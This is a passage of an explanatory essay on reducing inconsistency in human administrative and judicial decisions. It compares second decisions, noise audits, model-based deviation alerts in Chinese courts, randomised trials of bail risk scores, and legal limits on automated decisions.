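Another method is to have a second officer decide the same file without seeing the first decision. In the earlier example, officers underpaid by $200 on average with noise of $500, for a mean squared error of 290,000. Averaging two independent awards halves the squared noise from 250,000 to 125,000 but does not change the bias, so the mean squared error falls by 43%, to 165,000. However, a second decision on every file would require 40 more officers. English breast screening uses two readers because a missed cancer can be fatal, but few offices could justify the expense.

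A random sample takes much less work. Second decisions on 500 files would take two officers one year. If 20% of those pairs disagreed, the true rate would probably be between 16.5% and 23.5%. The office would then know how serious the problem was, although the other 9,500 applicants would still depend on a single officer.

A yearly noise audit, in which all 40 officers decide the same 20 files, takes 800 decisions, or the work of just over three officers. It shows who disagrees with whom and about what, but it doesn't reduce the variation until someone acts on the results. Asking people to think again may not be enough, since the disagreement among the experts on kingfisher disease barely changed when they made a second round of estimates.

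Structured scoring, second decisions on 500 files and the audit would together need about six and a half more officers, or 16% more staff. Those officers would cost far more than the $2.10 a year it would take to run Jev on every file, but this approach keeps people who can phone an applicant about a missing page. It doesn't reproduce the counterfactual test, so a refused applicant still couldn't find out whether her officer would have approved her without the missed rent payment.

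### Using a model to check the officers

To find decisions to review, the office could also fit a model to each officer's past decisions and run it on every new file after she had decided. If the model's answer differed from hers, the office would ask her to explain her decision.

Some evidence suggests that people's departures from their usual pattern are often mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a result from the New York bail study in which a model trained only to imitate the judges, and which applied their usual pattern consistently, did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

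In Harris County, however, Manchanda and colleagues could trace every unexplained bail decision they checked to a data error or to details missing from the database. If the grants office's model disagreed with officers at the rate found there, about 18%, it would produce 1,800 alerts a year. At ten minutes each, the explanations would take 300 hours. The office could manage that, but many of the explanations would probably show that the officer had a good reason to disagree with the model.

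A model of one officer's habits would also miss any bad habit she follows consistently. If she has always refused single parents, the model will predict those refusals and raise no alert. To find this kind of problem, the office has to compare her decisions with her colleagues'.

Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that the identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did. A few departed significantly from the norm, and even fewer did so for several kinds of crime. Wu would respect the discretion of judges close to the norm and concentrate on the outliers.

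Comparing officers' refusal rates is fairer than treating each unusual decision as suspicious, because good reasons for exceptions should roughly even out over many cases. Suppose an office refuses 40% of applicants and assigns files at random. An officer with 250 files would usually refuse between 34% and 46%, so one who refuses 55% should have to explain that rate. Even if all 40 officers applied the same standard, about two would fall outside that range by chance, so the office should use a wider range before accusing anybody, and should allow for the possibility that the majority is wrong.

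### China's deviation alerts

Chinese courts already use alerts on individual cases. The Supreme People's Court introduced the idea of "smart courts" in 2016, and *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) describes software that raises an alarm when a judge's decision strays too far from those in similar cases. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts were trying to build this "abnormal judgment warning" from a national database of judgments. Courts differ in what they flag and what happens next. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* reports that each court in the city of Yibin can choose which kinds of case trigger a warning to a higher court, where a person considers the matter.

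The strongest complaint is that alerts discourage justified exceptions. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and official documents to describe how judges must search for similar cases before they rule, with court authorities often deciding what counts as similar. A judge whose draft departs from earlier rulings must justify it to the court's leadership before proceeding, and some platforms propose a correction. One provincial high court described the change as a move to "algorithm-watching-person". Luo concludes that courts force unusual cases into standard templates, but doesn't measure how often an alert changes a ruling.

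The alerts may be unreliable. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that the courts' data are incomplete and their algorithms often untested. Two cases that look alike in a database may differ in ways that matter, as the Harris County assaults did.

*China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, said in March 2026 that AI must remain an assistant and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. That makes the judge responsible for the ruling, but the judge is still under pressure to follow the alert, because ignoring it means having to defend the ruling in advance to the people who run the court.

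Suppose a grants officer departs from the usual pattern in 20 cases a year, 12 of them for good reasons and eight by mistake. If having to justify herself makes her give up half of each kind of departure, she corrects four mistakes but makes six new ones, so her decisions become more consistent but less accurate.

In *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, Liu (2026) argues that a reasonable departure from similar cases helps to adjust the principle that like cases deserve like results. Judges should therefore be free to depart, but they must give special reasons showing how the facts, the values at stake or the interpretation of the law differ. If those reasons appear in the ruling, the parties and an appeal court can test them, which is very different from requiring the judge to persuade a superior beforehand.

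The grants office could reduce the pressure by sending explanations to a reviewer with no say over promotions. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of ordinary decisions, so that following the pattern doesn't always avoid paperwork.

### A judge, a score, or both

Most courts that use models show judges a prediction before they decide. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and their colleagues tested this practice with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their first paper on it, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), says the trial was, to their knowledge, the first to test risk scores with real judges, though researchers had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

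The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomly chose which cases came to the judge with the score and recommendation.

The published results, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The researchers counted it as a mistake to release someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or to set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested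 for one if released.

Nobody can directly observe a needless demand for bail, but randomisation makes it possible to compare cases decided with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants with the same underlying risks. With the score, the judge releases ten more people, and four more of those released are rearrested. The score has then added four mistaken releases and prevented six needless demands for bail, so there are two fewer mistakes overall.

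The score on its own is harder to assess, because a judge made every decision in the trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) connects this to the selective labels problem, in which nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. If a model would approve 100 applicants whom a loan officer refused, it could have made anywhere from 100 fewer mistakes than the officer on those people to 100 more. The researchers therefore calculated a range for the difference and narrowed it by combining both groups in the trial.

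In Dane County, the range still showed that following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. When the score and the judge disagreed, the score tended to be harsher, and in those cases the outcome is visible. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is rearrested, the results favour the judge. Below that ratio they are inconclusive, and they did not favour the score alone at any ratio the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

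Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide using the same inputs as the score. It too was harsher than the judge. Current models are much more capable, but no model could work out from a list of previous convictions what the judge learned in court.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them mainly as an illustration of their method. They also cover only one simple score, which uses the same formula in every jurisdiction. The New York model was trained on local cases and looked better than the judges in simulations, so the Wisconsin result is a reason to test each model before replacing anyone with it.

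A later trial in Utah shows how much a model's effect depends on the people who use it. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the score. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score, and 23.6% when they did. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of crime. The more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail, the better the decisions made with the score look.

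Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what happens if a judge releases someone. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. The score rates them the same, although bail would reduce the risk only in the first case.

### Choosing task by task

These mixed results fit the view of Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that officials should choose between human and digital procedures case by case. They argue that government already runs on algorithms, in the sense of human procedures that are often opaque, biased and inconsistent.

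Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, sets out three preconditions for a digital procedure:

- Its goal must be precise enough to express mathematically. "Decide eligibility accurately" may qualify, but "decide accurately and fairly" doesn't until someone defines fairness and says how much accuracy to give up for it.
- There must be data on many similar cases. X-rays of miners' lungs might qualify, whereas asylum seekers' fears of persecution may be too varied.
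- The data must resemble the cases the model will decide, and staff must be able to retrain it when the world changes.

If a task meets these conditions, officials should ask whether the model would do the job better, how it would treat the people directly affected, and what it would do to everyone else. Coglianese suggests rating each option on each of these criteria, and doesn't expect a single figure to settle the choice. He also recommends running the model alongside staff for a while, and evaluating it soon after any switch, before the office loses the people it would need to switch back.

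The grants office has 10,000 cases a year, which helps it meet the second condition. It would struggle to meet the first if the law defines hardship loosely, and the third in a recession, when people with no history of debt start to apply.

Coglianese and Lai are right that an imperfect model can be better than an imperfect office. But they compare automation with the status quo, which is too weak a test if the office has never tried structured scoring or second decisions. A model might outperform 40 officers working without guidance but do worse than the same officers after a year of noise audits, so a fair test would compare it with the officers under both conditions.

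### Decisions the law reserves for people

Even if the model is the better option, the office may not be legally free to choose it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Adding a person who nearly always follows the score may therefore not avoid the rule.

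Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data, so a British grants office that fed doctors' notes to its model would still need explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a stricter public-interest test.

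Some American states reserve particular decisions for people instead. California lets health insurers use AI to help review claims, but since January 2025 only a licensed clinician may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona passed a similar law requiring a medical director to personally review such refusals. The insurer's software can still approve treatment by itself.

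This one-sided rule would suit the grants office too. The model could approve the clearest applications, and an officer would decide every case that might be refused. This would save less money than full automation, and it would protect applicants only if officers had time to read the files, as Cigna's doctors apparently did not.

The table shows how the evidence might guide an office that is free to choose.

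| Kind of decision | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clearly defined and easy to reverse | Finding duplicate applications | Replacement, with a person to handle complaints |
| Clear approvals where a mistake costs little | Granting a small, well-documented claim | Replacement for approvals only |
| Frequent, but often dependent on facts outside the data | Bail, or refusing a hardship grant | Model as a check after a person decides |
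| Rare, or with disputed aims | Asylum, or an applicant just out of prison | Structured human judgement with a blind second decision |
| Refusals that need professional judgement | Denying medical treatment | Structured human judgement, with a model as a check |
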